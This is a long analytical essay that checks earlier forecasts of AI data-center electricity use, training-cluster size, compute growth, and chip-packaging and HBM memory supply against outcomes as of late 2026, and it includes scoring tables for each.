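In Masanet's figures, the amount of computing done in data centers rose by a factor of 6.5 between 2010 and 2018, while their electricity use rose by a factor of 1.06. The electricity used per unit of computing must therefore have fallen by 84%, or about 20% a year. If it had stayed fixed, data centers would have used about 1,260 TWh in 2018 instead of 205 TWh.

Andrae and Edler's best case could still prove about right. *Powering Data* (Prasad, Kim and Wagner, 2026) gives the IEA's base case for 2030 as 945 TWh, including about 430 TWh for the United States. If the Berkeley figure of 649 TWh is right for the United States and the IEA is right about everywhere else, the world total would be about 1,160 TWh. But AI would then account for much of the growth, and Andrae and Edler wrote before large language models existed.

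### When flat forecasts stopped working

Utilities made the opposite mistake by expecting slow growth to continue after US electricity generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade. *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, notes that utilities had just raised their forecast of total growth over the next five years from 2.6% to 4.7%, which is still less than 1% a year.

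The forecasts have since risen much further. NERC's 2025 assessment, as Smith and colleagues use it, implies that US electricity use will grow by about a third between 2024 and 2030, or roughly 5% a year. They expect data centers to account for 33% of the increase. The utilities' earlier figures were for peak demand and NERC's are for annual energy use, but that difference is far too small to explain the rise in the forecasts.

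Forecasts of flat demand were accurate for years because efficiency gains offset growth in computing, but those gains could not keep up with AI. Epoch AI finds that AI hardware becomes about 40% more efficient each year, which is faster than the improvement in Masanet's figures. The computing capacity of the largest site, however, was growing 3.3-fold a year. A forecaster who had concluded from 1999 that efficiency gains would always offset growth would have missed this change.

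Lovins came close to making that mistake. In May 2025 he wrote that AI's electricity demand had "scarcely yet emerged from the noise" and put AI at 11% of the power that data centers would use worldwide that year. Our World in Data gives the IEA's total for 2025 as about 485 TWh, and 11% of that is 53 TWh, an average of 6 GW. Epoch's estimate of AI capacity rose from about 13 GW to 30 GW during the year. At 70% utilization, that capacity would have drawn around 14 GW on average, more than twice Lovins's figure. Some of those chips were not yet installed, but that explains only part of the difference.

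Grid operators may now be overcorrecting. Lovins reports that ERCOT, the Texas operator, expected its peak load to rise from 85.5 GW in August 2023 to 148 GW in 2030. The peak reached a record 91 GW in July 2026. It has grown by about 2% a year since 2023 and would have to grow by 13% a year from now on to reach 148 GW by 2030. Data centers could still cause a sudden jump, particularly once the state's pause on connections ends, but a planner who had built for the growth ERCOT forecast would have a lot of spare capacity today.

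### Scores for the AI forecasts

Epoch AI published its power model in August 2024, two months after Aschenbrenner's essays. In April 2025, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from a dataset of 500 systems. EPRI and Epoch AI published *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) that August, and in a companion analysis Epoch AI forecast that the largest single training run in 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) gives worldwide totals for AI power demand. Elon Musk and the research firm Gartner predicted power shortages and gave dates for them.

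| Forecast | Evidence at the end of November 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 6 GW for one training run in 2030 | Largest site about 1.7 GW; largest run unknown | Too early to score |
| Epoch AI: 30 GW of US AI capacity in 2030 | Roughly 23–35 GW | Too low; reached three or four years early |
| Situational Awareness: 100 MW cluster in 2024 | About 150 MW | Right year, a little low |
| Situational Awareness: 1 GW cluster in 2026 | About 1.7 GW | Right year, low |
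| Situational Awareness: 10 GW cluster in 2028 | Largest planned site about 3 GW | Likely to miss |
| Pilz and colleagues: 9 GW system in June 2030 | About twice the power expected by now | Ahead of its path |
| EPRI: 1–2 GW for one run by 2028 | Sites of that size exist | Too early, but plausible |
| Epoch AI: 4–16 GW for one run in 2030 | No run of known size since 2025 | Too early to score |
| RAND: 10 GW added worldwide in 2025 | About 13 GW | Hit |
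| RAND: 68 GW worldwide in 2027 | About 46 GW | Too early; may be low |
| RAND: 327 GW worldwide in 2030 | About 46 GW | Too early; looks high |
| IEA: 945 TWh for all data centers in 2030 | 485 TWh in 2025 | Slightly ahead of its path |
| Musk: not enough power for all the chips in 2025 | True of Microsoft, doubtful for the world | Partly right |
| Gartner: power constrains 40% of AI data centers by 2027 | No agreed measure | Hard to score |

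The site figures include cooling and power losses. The largest site is xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch AI puts at 1,246 MW of IT power, or about 1.7 GW in total with Epoch's usual overhead factor of 1.4. A site's power is only an upper limit on the power a training run there can use, because an operator can divide the site among several jobs and customers.

### How Epoch got 6 GW

Epoch started from Llama 3.1 405B, with its 4 × 10^25 FLOP and peak demand of 27 MW, and expected the largest run of 2030 to use 5,000 times as much compute, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. It then allowed for three changes that would reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute:

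1. Chips would do more work per watt. At the historical rate of 28% a year, the gain over six years is about 4-fold (1.28^6 = 4.4).
2. Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which roughly doubles the work per watt.
3. Training runs would get longer by 20% a year, or about 3-fold in six years, so that they could use the same energy at a lower rate. Llama's 72 days would become about 216.

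Together these changes reduce the power needed by a factor of 24:

27 MW × 5,000 / (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 GW

Epoch rounded this to 6 GW. It avoided the error of 1999 by allowing for efficiency, number format and longer runs. Without those adjustments, its estimate would have been 135 GW, more than a quarter of average US power production in 2023.

The assumption that training runs would get longer is the weakest of the three. A company that trains a model for seven months ends up with a seven-month-old design, while its competitors have had time to improve their methods. The 6 GW estimate would rise to about 9.5 GW if runs got longer by 10% a year, and to 17 GW if they did not get longer. By 2025, EPRI and Epoch expected run length to grow by only 10–20% a year, down from recent rates of 25–50%, because runs already exceeded 100 days. This slower growth largely explains why Epoch's later range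 extends to 16 GW.

The training runs that used the most power, among those EPRI could identify in 2025, were for xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, at around 150 MW. At the historical growth rate of 2.2-fold a year, the largest runs would need 7.7 GW in 2030. The forecasts agree well, but they share much of their data and several researchers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be.

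### Why 30 GW was too low

Epoch estimated US capacity for AI separately, by subtracting other uses from the total for data centers. It put the capacity of all US data centers at about 40 GW in 2024 and assumed growth of 15% a year, which gives about 90 GW in 2030. It assumed that other uses, such as websites and ordinary cloud computing, would grow by 8% a year, from 37 GW to about 60 GW. That left 30 GW for AI, ten times as much as in 2024.

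Nobody publishes a US figure for total AI capacity including cooling, so we have to estimate one to compare this with the present. The 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide have a total capacity of 20.4 GW. In September, Epoch AI estimated that its list covered about 44% of the world's AI compute, so the world total would be about 46 GW. The United States has almost half of the world's data center power and, according to Pilz and colleagues, about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Applying these shares to the world total gives an estimate of 23 to 35 GW of AI capacity in the United States.

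The true total could be higher than 46 GW because the untracked sites probably have older chips, which need more power for the same computing. It could be lower if Epoch's list has become more complete since September. But even 20 GW in the United States today would be well above the forecast, which implied about 8 GW by the end of 2026.

The problem with Epoch's forecast was its growth rate, not its starting point. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, which at 50% utilization implies 44 GW of capacity, close to Epoch's 40 GW. But the Berkeley forecast implies that capacity will grow 22% a year and reach 148 GW in 2030, compared with Epoch's 15% and 90 GW. If other uses still take 60 GW, that leaves 88 GW for AI, almost three times Epoch's figure. Ostrovsky similarly estimates 100 GW for US AI data centers by the end of the decade.

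Subtracting other uses from total capacity turned a moderate error in the total into a proportionally much larger error in the capacity left for AI. Epoch considered total capacity growth of 10% to 30% achievable. With other uses fixed at 60 GW, that range leaves between 11 GW and 133 GW for AI.

The 15% came largely from projections by utilities and banks. Dominion, the main utility in Northern Virginia, was planning for data center growth of 10–15% a year, although its data center demand had grown by 24% a year since 2017. Epoch's estimate therefore reflected some of the caution utilities had developed when electricity demand was flat. Epoch expected about 10 GW of data center capacity in Northern Virginia by 2030, but S&P Global's forecast for the whole state was already 12.1 GW for 2025. Epoch warned that its method was "arguably conservative", since it used forecasts of actual growth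 to estimate what was feasible.

### Cluster sizes by year

Aschenbrenner made the boldest of these forecasts, and it has been accurate so far. He expected the largest training cluster to have about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2024, a million in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 1 became the first site with 100,000 when it opened in September 2024. Colossus 2 passed a million in 2026 and now has about 1.5 million.

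Aschenbrenner's power figures are less reliable because he assumed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent in every year. That was too low for 2024, when the figure was about 1.5. Colossus 2 needs about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, 10 million H100-equivalents would need about 6 GW in 2028 instead of 10 GW, and 100 million would need about 31 GW in 2030 instead of 100 GW. Aschenbrenner thought further efficiency gains would be limited. His estimate of a 100 GW cluster, which would use more than 20% of current US electricity production, largely repeats the mistake in the 1999 forecast.

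The 2028 forecast may also prove somewhat too high for computing capacity. The largest site that Epoch AI expects that year is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power, or about 3 GW in total. With as much computing capacity per megawatt as Epoch projects for OpenAI's New Mexico campus, it would have about 6 million H100-equivalents, or 60% of Aschenbrenner's figure. If record capacity kept growing at its past rate, it would close that gap in about five months. Linking several campuses could still produce a cluster of 10 million H100-equivalents.

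Pilz and colleagues were more cautious. They found that the power of the leading systems had doubled every 13 months, and they projected that trend forward from Colossus 1, which had 300 MW in March 2025. On that trend, the leading system would have about 870 MW now, half of what Colossus 2 has. Their forecast of 9 GW for June 2030 would come true even if the leading system's power doubled only every 18 months from now on. It therefore looks safe unless companies spread their growth over many medium-sized sites.

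RAND forecast that the largest training site would need up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, as quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. Several sites have already reached 1 GW, two years early, though it's not public whether anyone has used a whole gigawatt for one training run.

### World totals

RAND estimated that AI data centers would add 10 GW in 2025, which corresponds to the total of about 21 GW that ITU gives. Epoch's later figure was much higher, at 30 GW. In August 2025, EPRI and Epoch had put the United States at only 5 GW. That is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later, unless the US share was very small. Some of AI's apparent growth may therefore be capacity that forecasters had previously missed.

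World capacity would have to grow by about 60% a year from 46 GW to reach RAND's figure of 327 GW in 2030. That is slower than recent growth but would be hard to sustain at this scale. The Berkeley forecast leaves about 88 GW for AI in the United States, which implies 117 to 176 GW worldwide if the US has between half and three-quarters of the total. RAND extrapolated from chip supply, so its 2030 figure is better read as potential demand.

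The IEA forecasts much slower growth because it covers all data centers, and AI still made up a minority of them. Data centers used 415 TWh in 2024, according to Brookings. Reaching the forecast 945 TWh in 2030 would require growth of 14.7% a year, and the IEA's estimate for 2025 is 17% above the 2024 figure. A single year of growth is weak evidence that the forecast is right, especially since the two figures come from different editions.

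The accuracy of one earlier forecast depends on whether cryptocurrency mining is counted. Brookings cites an estimate that data centers could use almost 1,050 TWh by 2026, which was the top of a range the IEA published in January 2024 and included mining. That is more than twice the 485 TWh for 2025, which excludes mining. A series from the Energy Institute and S&P Global that includes mining reached 788 TWh in 2025, so the forecast is probably too high by a quarter or less. For the United States alone, Canary Media reports an estimate of nearly 313 TWh for 2025, far above the roughly 240 TWh on the Berkeley path.

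The Berkeley forecasts show how errors can cancel. Smith and colleagues now expect demand of 464 TWh in 2028, in the middle of the laboratory's 2024 range. In the market data they rely on, expected shipments of AI chips in 2030 have fallen by as much as half, while forecasts of revenue from those chips have risen. Companies are buying fewer but larger chips that each draw more power. A forecaster who updated only the number of chips would have halved the demand forecast, while updating only the power per chip would have led to a large overestimate.

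### Claims of shortage

In early 2024 Musk predicted that by 2025 companies would be unable to find enough electricity to run all their chips. In late 2025 Satya Nadella said Microsoft had chips it could not plug in, which fits the prediction and its date. Worldwide, though, ordinary delays could explain most of the gap between the chips sold and the data centers opened that year. Musk's company xAI had powered Colossus 1 within months by bringing in gas turbines. Another of his companies, Tesla, sells batteries to sites that use a lot of electricity.

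He repeated the forecast in January 2026, saying that manufacturers might produce more chips than companies could switch on later that year. The evidence so far suggests otherwise, since buyers spent the year competing for memory. A large stock of idle chips would still prove him right, but nobody has reported one.

Gartner predicted in November 2024 that power availability would constrain the operation of 40% of existing AI data centers by 2027. The prediction has a number and a date, but it is unclear what counts as constrained. A site that cuts its load for 20 hours a year might qualify, and so might one that has to wait two years to expand. Depending on the definition, the share of constrained sites in 2027 could be 10% or 80%.

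BNEF, a research firm that sells energy forecasts, expects the United States to add 63 GW less AI data center capacity between 2023 and 2033 because of limits on energy than the 207 GW it would add if chip supply were the only limit. We can't check this forecast until 2033, and even then, additions could have fallen short because companies bought fewer chips or put them in other countries. To confirm that energy was the cause, someone would have to show that chips and customers were available for the missing 63 GW but power was not.

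Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that power was already the binding constraint on building 1 GW clusters by 2026. Developers found power for the first of these faster than he feared, and the clusters arrived in 2026. He made a partly offsetting error about the longer run, when building 100 GW will be harder than he expected. He thought developers could build combined-cycle gas plants in about two years, and 100 GW of them for $100 billion. New turbines alone now take three years or more to arrive, and an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including spare generators.

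### Stargate: announced and delivered

Companies' announcements are also forecasts, and Stargate is the largest one that outsiders have checked site by site. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the $500 billion project in January 2025, and OpenAI committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reports that more than half a year after the announcement, the partners apparently had no firm contracts for new buildings. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, they were planning only one small data center by the end of the year.

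By April 2026 the Stargate project had seven US sites. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) used satellite images, permits and company statements to estimate each site's capacity, including cooling.

| Site | Planned capacity | Construction began | State in April 2026 | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q2 2024 | 0.3 GW operating | Q4 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Q3 2025 | Roof going onto first building | Q4 2028 |
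| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Q4 2025 | Foundations | Q4 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Q3 2025 | Steel frame and roof of first building | Q4 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Q1 2026 | Foundations | Q4 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Q4 2025 | Foundations | Q4 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Q4 2025 | Some land cleared | Unknown |

The planned total is over 9 GW by 2029, of which 0.3 GW, or about 3%, was operating. Later that April, OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced that the company had already passed its 10 GW goal. Both figures can be true because the goal was to secure capacity, and a signed contract counts toward it long before the data center is built.

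Even the 0.3 GW figure was hard to establish. Epoch AI first reported 0.6 GW on April 17, because four of Abilene's eight buildings looked ready. Days later, a post by Oracle implied that only 0.2 GW of computing equipment was running, or about 0.3 GW with cooling. Epoch AI then moved the 0.6 GW milestone to late May and the last two buildings from July to November, according to its *Changelog* (2026).

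Abilene seems to have kept to the revised schedule. At the end of November, Epoch AI estimated that it had 824 MW of IT power (about 1.15 GW with cooling) and slightly more than the planned million H100-equivalents. The share of Stargate's capacity in operation rose from about 3% to about 12% in seven months. But construction at Abilene began in 2024, before the partners announced Stargate, and no site started since the announcement had reached a comparable scale.

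OpenAI has also dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 GW and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took over the adjacent 900 MW site. A company can therefore fall short of its announced plan while the country still ends up with the same number of data centers.

Most of the remaining capacity, 8.1 GW across five sites, is due in the last quarter of 2028. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expects OpenAI to have a total of about 2.2 GW operating at the end of 2027. If that is right, OpenAI would have to add about 7 GW in 2028 to finish on schedule, more than all the sites on Epoch's worldwide list added in 2025. The New Mexico campus, the largest of the seven, also faces delays to its permits and its gas pipeline. Expecting all 9 GW by the end of 2028 is probably a year too early, but most of it could well exist by the end of 2029.

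## How forecasts of chip and memory shortages fared

At first, forecasters expected companies to run out of money for AI, and worries about memory supply came later. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 blog post better known as "AI and Compute", started the debate. It reported that AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself to play Go, used 300,000 times as much training compute as AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. This was an increase of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.4 months.

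OpenAI expected that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run, and that physics would limit the efficiency of each chip. But the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware, so OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a congressional committee to expect it to last five more years.

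In *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, Garfinkel replied that the same data could be a reason to expect extremely capable systems later, not sooner. If progress needs compute to grow tenfold a year, it should slow once nobody can pay for that growth.

### When the money would run out

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, estimated when that would happen. He assumed that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that computing would get ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. Compute was growing so much faster than prices were falling that the cost of the largest run would still rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. If T is that period and C is the most anyone would pay for one run, the trend can last

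years = T × log10(C / $10 million)

For a company, Carey set C at $20 billion, roughly the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google. That gives 3.7 to 4.6 years, so the trend would end in 2022 or early 2023. For the US government he used $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. That gives five to six years, and a thousandfold improvement in hardware would add three or four more. (One of his footnotes confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. Correcting it shortens the company estimate to 3.5–4.2 years.)

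Jérôme Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, thought the limit was closer. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019) quotes him as saying that Facebook and Google were already reaching the most compute they could afford for one experiment. Becker's Hospital Review's *Facebook VP* reports that he said in December 2019 that the cost of an experiment, then seven figures, would never reach nine or ten figures because "nobody can afford that".

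*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected the cost of continuing OpenAI's compute trend at the cloud prices of the time and compared it with the costs of famous projects.

| The largest model would cost as much as | Amount | Date on the trend line |
|---|---|---|
| The National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
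| The search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| A year of the Apollo program, as a share of GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| The whole US economy | One year's GDP | June 2026 |

Lohn and Musser thought it unlikely that a single model would reach even the Higgs figure in the near term. They expected the trend to break within two to three years, if it hadn't already. Halving the price of computing every two years would only move the last date to May 2027.

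Lohn and Musser also named chip supply as a limit. In CSET's *AI and Compute*, they estimated that data centers received about 35 million AI chips a year. Three years' supply of these chips, each running at 163 trillion operations a second for three more years, would do about as much computation as the trend line required for one model in December 2025. The supply estimate was far too high. Lohn and Musser had assumed that data centers received 37% of Nvidia's chips because data centers provided 37% of its revenue, although data center chips cost much more than gaming chips. This assumption gave 28 million Nvidia chips a year, while Epoch AI reports that Nvidia shipped 2.64 million data center GPUs in 2022.

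Lohn and Musser had warned that their count was probably too high. Because the trend line rises tenfold every 11 months, a tenfold error in supply moves the projected date by only 11 months, in this case to about January 2025.

### What training compute did

The older forecasts measure compute in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work that a machine doing 10^15 operations a second completes in a day (8.64 × 10^19 FLOP). In the table, the trend line for GPT-4 and Grok 4 extends from the one million petaFLOPS-days that Lohn and Musser gave for the end of 2021.

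| Model | Year | Petaflops-days used | On the trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3,640 | 20,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 230,000 | About 20 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | About 5.8 million | About 6 billion |

AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaFLOPS-days in 2017, so the record had only about doubled by the time of GPT-3. The trend ended almost as soon as OpenAI described it. Carey's cost limit can't have been the reason, because GPT-3 cost perhaps $4.6 million to train and his limit for a company was over 4,000 times higher.

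A better explanation is that AlphaGo Zero was far ahead of a slower trend. Training compute grew about fivefold a year from AlexNet to Grok 4, the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Studies that include more models find similar rates. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* found fourfold growth a year, and Pilz and colleagues found 4.1-fold growth a year since 2010. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, gives fivefold growth a year for frontier language models since 2020.

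Carey, Pesenti, and Lohn and Musser were all right that tenfold growth couldn't last. But Pesenti concluded that scaling itself was almost over, and Lohn and Musser concluded that progress would have to depend much more on better algorithms. They suggested that GPT-4 had been slow to arrive because OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products. OpenAI released GPT-4 fourteen months later. Lohn and Musser had estimated that it would need at least 450,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute, only about twice Epoch's later estimate of what OpenAI used.

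Training costs have reached nine figures, passing Pesenti's ceiling. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's data to put the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4. No known run has cost a billion dollars, so none has reached the sums that Carey thought implausible for one model, as did Lohn and Musser.

Total spending on computing has gone well beyond what earlier forecasters considered. Epoch AI put the capital cost of Amazon's New Carlisle site at $35 billion when it had about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is more than Carey thought a company would pay for a whole experiment. If the owner spread that cost over five years, a 100-day run on the site would account for about $1.9 billion of it. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year, as much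 as OpenAI thought the whole world spent on computer hardware in 2018. Carey based his limit on what one run might cost, and didn't foresee that companies would buy chips on this scale mainly because they could also sell the output.

A more recent forecast, Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, predicts a gradual slowdown instead of an end to growth. Epoch AI expects investors unsure of their returns to pay for growth in steps, checking the results of each before paying for the next. It also expects every tenfold increase in compute to add about a year between the start of a project and its product. It's too early to score the forecast. Epoch AI finds some signs that growth in chip sales has slowed since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

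### The GPU shortage of 2023

After ChatGPT's release, companies ordered more H100s than Nvidia could deliver. In September 2023 TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, said the shortage was of CoWoS packaging, not the chips themselves. TSMC could meet about 80% of its customers' demand for packaging, and he expected it to catch up by about early 2025.

If demand had stayed the same, TSMC would have needed only 25% more capacity, which would have taken about three months to add at the rate it expanded in 2024. But demand kept growing. According to figures compiled by Epoch AI, Nvidia's data center revenue rose from $15.0 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023 to $47.5 billion the next year and $115.3 billion the year after. Even in 2023, the year of the shortage, Nvidia shipped 42% more data center GPUs than in 2022, and the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew at a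 rate of about sixfold a year.

Liu was largely right about the cause, though Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes logic wafers, packaging and HBM as all in tight supply since 2023. His date is harder to judge. Epoch AI thinks packaging stopped being the main bottleneck in early 2025, when he expected relief, but only because memory became scarcer. The four big chip designers still used more than 90% of CoWoS capacity that year. TSMC had become less optimistic by July 2024, when C.C. Wei told investors that packaging would stay very tight through 2025 and that he hoped it would ease in 2026.

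Liu also had an incentive to call the shortage temporary, since customers who expect relief in 18 months are less likely to move their chip designs to another supplier.

### Epoch's forecast of chip output

In the August 2024 study that also contained the 6 GW power forecast, Epoch AI predicted that production of AI processor dies would grow by 30–100% a year through 2030. It based this range on packaging and HBM, which it identified as the main constraints on chip production. According to Epoch's later figures, CoWoS packaging capacity grew faster than that.

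| Year-end | CoWoS wafers a month | Growth at the midpoints | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 159% | 119–208% |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 87% | 63–114% |

Capacity grew by an average of 120% a year over the two years, or by 102% a year using the top of the 2023 range and the bottom of the 2025 range. The study's forecast of 33,000–35,000 wafers a month by the end of 2024 was about 9% too low, though it was made only four months earlier. TSMC's announced plan to expand by 60% a year through 2026 was also too low. At that rate, capacity would have risen from 37,500 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 60,000 at the end of 2025, but it reached about 70,000.

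Packaging capacity is only a proxy for the number of chips. Judging by chip sales, Epoch's forecast, which counted dies, has been too low so far. The computing power of chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A B200 does 2.3 times the work of an H100 and came out two years later, so performance per chip rose roughly 50% a year and the number of finished chips grew about 65% a year. That rate is well within Epoch's range, but a B200 contains two large dies, each only slightly faster than the single die in an H100, so the number of dies grew by roughly 130% a year. The forecast runs to 2030, and the average could still fall back into the range if growth slows.

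Epoch also calculated that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in 2030 would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one developer could obtain at most a fifth of the world's total, the world would need about 100 million. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts total sales by late 2025 at more than 15 million. Epoch expects Nvidia alone to add about 23 million in 2026. Even if Nvidia's sales then stayed at that level and nobody else sold any chips, the total would pass 100 million in 2029, before subtracting any scrapped chips.

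The study's median forecast was higher, at about 100 million H100-equivalents that could be available for one run. If a single developer owned a quarter of the world's chips and used 80% of them for training, the world would need 500 million. To reach that total by the end of 2030, yearly sales would have to grow by about 75% a year from Nvidia's 2026 level, which is slower than the recent rate.

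Epoch's study was right that logic wafers were not the main limit in the near term. Epoch expected AI to use about 20% of advanced wafers on average through 2030. It also considered a scenario in which Nvidia outbid Apple and Qualcomm and took over TSMC's best production lines, but left it out of the main forecast. That scenario now deserves more weight because, although AI's share was still only 12% in 2025, within months TSMC's customers were calling wafers their biggest constraint. Epoch also ranked power as the limit likely to come first. That looks doubtful, since memory was probably tighter in 2026, though the ranking was for much larger training runs than today's.

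### Forecasts of the memory market

According to the same study, SK hynix expected demand for HBM to grow by 60% a year in the medium to long term, and an unnamed analyst firm expected production volume to grow by 45% a year from 2023 to 2028.

The analyst firm's forecast was much too low for the first two years. The study projected that HBM volume would double or triple in 2024, and the market grew another 94% in dollars in 2025. If volume grew as projected in 2024 and prices changed little in 2025, the industry made four to six times as much HBM in 2025 as in 2023. At 45% a year, it would have made only 2.1 times as much in 2025 and would have reached four to six times as much in 2027 or 2028.

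Epoch thought SK hynix's forecast of 60% annual growth probably referred to revenue, in which case it was also too low for 2025. It may be even further off in 2027, when Samsung and SK hynix reportedly plan to ship 47% more HBM. TrendForce expects the average price to rise by 121% that year, so their combined HBM revenue would more than triple. If SK hynix meant volume, 60% could be about right, or even a little high.

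Micron raised its forecasts of the HBM market several times. In September 2024 it expected HBM sales by all makers to exceed $25 billion in 2025. It raised this to over $30 billion in December and over $35 billion the following March. It also raised its estimate for 2024 from $16 billion to $18 billion. In December 2025 it forecast that the market would reach $100 billion in 2028 instead of 2030.

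The HBM market may pass $100 billion even earlier, by 2027. Samsung and SK hynix reportedly plan to ship 44 billion gigabits that year. If they do, and the average price rises by 121% from $1.50 per gigabit, their combined HBM revenue would be about $146 billion. The shipment plans come from secondhand reports and the price is a forecast, but revenue would have to fall more than 30% short of this estimate for the market to stay below $100 billion.

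Others also use Micron's $35 billion figure to score HBM forecasts, although Micron has an interest in making the market look large. Epoch AI's estimates, based on the number of chips sold and the memory in each, provide a partial check. They put HBM spending by the four big chip designers at about $12 billion in 2024 and $32 billion in 2025. That spending grew faster than Micron's market total, so Micron doesn't seem to have exaggerated the growth.

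### The glut that didn't come

Some banks expected a surplus of HBM. In September 2024 Morgan Stanley lowered its rating on SK hynix by two steps and cut its share price target by more than half, warning that HBM supply could exceed demand in 2025. In July 2025 Goldman Sachs expected HBM prices to fall by a double-digit percentage in 2026.

Neither forecast came true. In 2025 the four designers took over 90% of the HBM supply. The price per gigabit seems to have stayed roughly level from late 2024 into 2026, and makers then sold much of their 2027 output at far higher prices. Morgan Stanley was partly right about ordinary DRAM, which briefly got cheaper in late 2024.

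The glut forecasts probably missed for two reasons. First, planned capacity can overstate usable memory, because a maker with low yields can fill a new line with wafers and still produce few good stacks, as happened to Samsung in 2025. Second, forecasters who had the number of chips right could still underestimate demand, because each new chip needed more memory. The added memory also raised memory's share of AI chip component costs from 52% in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19% to 15%, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip component cost shares*.

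A forecast of a glut can also come true later than predicted. Each of the last four DRAM shortages ended in a price collapse, so an analyst who has predicted one every year since 2024 may be right in 2028, though too late to help anyone who acted on the first prediction.

### Which way the errors went

Most forecasters who were close to the supply chain named the right limit and underestimated how fast it would grow.

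| Forecaster | Stake | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Develops AI | Tenfold growth in compute for several more years | Too high |
| Pesenti, 2019 | Worked for a large chip buyer | No nine-figure experiments | Too low |
| TSMC, by 2024 | Sells packaging | Capacity up 60% a year | Too low; up 87% in 2025 |
| SK hynix, by 2024 | Sells HBM | HBM demand up 60% a year | Too low for 2025 if it meant revenue |
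| Epoch AI, 2024 | None obvious | Die output up 30–100% a year | Probably too low so far |
| Micron, 2024 | Sells HBM | HBM market over $25 billion in 2025 | Too low; $35 billion |
| Morgan Stanley, 2024 | Advises investors | HBM glut in 2025 | Wrong |

In these cases, sellers understated growth. Investors punish a company for missing a public target more than they reward it for setting a high one, so suppliers tend to announce only the expansion they are sure of. A modest forecast of supply also helps to keep prices up. Suppliers' profit from shortages is therefore not reason enough to dismiss their warnings of shortage until 2028 or 2030. However, their record of underestimating demand in a boom is weak evidence of how well they would foresee its end.

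The errors are also closer to one mistake than to four independent ones, because TSMC, SK hynix, Micron and Epoch all made their forecasts in the same two years and underestimated the same surge in spending after ChatGPT. If AI revenue had disappointed in 2025, all four forecasts might have been too high, and Morgan Stanley's would look right.

These cases are also a biased sample, because people remember and quote a forecast mainly when it was bold or badly wrong. A correct forecast from 2023 that packaging would be tight for a year or two is harder to find than Pesenti's statement that nobody could afford a nine-figure experiment. Suppliers are overrepresented too, because transcripts of their earnings calls are available, while most analysts' notes go only to paying clients. A fair test would collect every published forecast from a given month, such as September 2024, before checking how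 any turned out.

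## What a slower supply of compute would do to AI timelines

Forecasts of chips, memory and power matter partly because people use them in AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI systems will reach some level of ability. Most timelines extend a trend from years when compute grew several-fold a year. A shortage that slowed this growth would probably delay the milestones, by an amount that depends on how much of the past progress came from compute.

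### Three routes from compute to capability

Developers can use more compute to train larger models, run more experiments, or let finished models run for longer. Shortages of memory and power affect these uses differently.

A large training run needs many chips working in step, so it depends on how much power a company can get at one site or a few linked ones. *AI in 2030*, an Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, says a company that couldn't get enough power would shift more of its compute toward inference. Memory speed matters less for these training runs, except during reinforcement learning.

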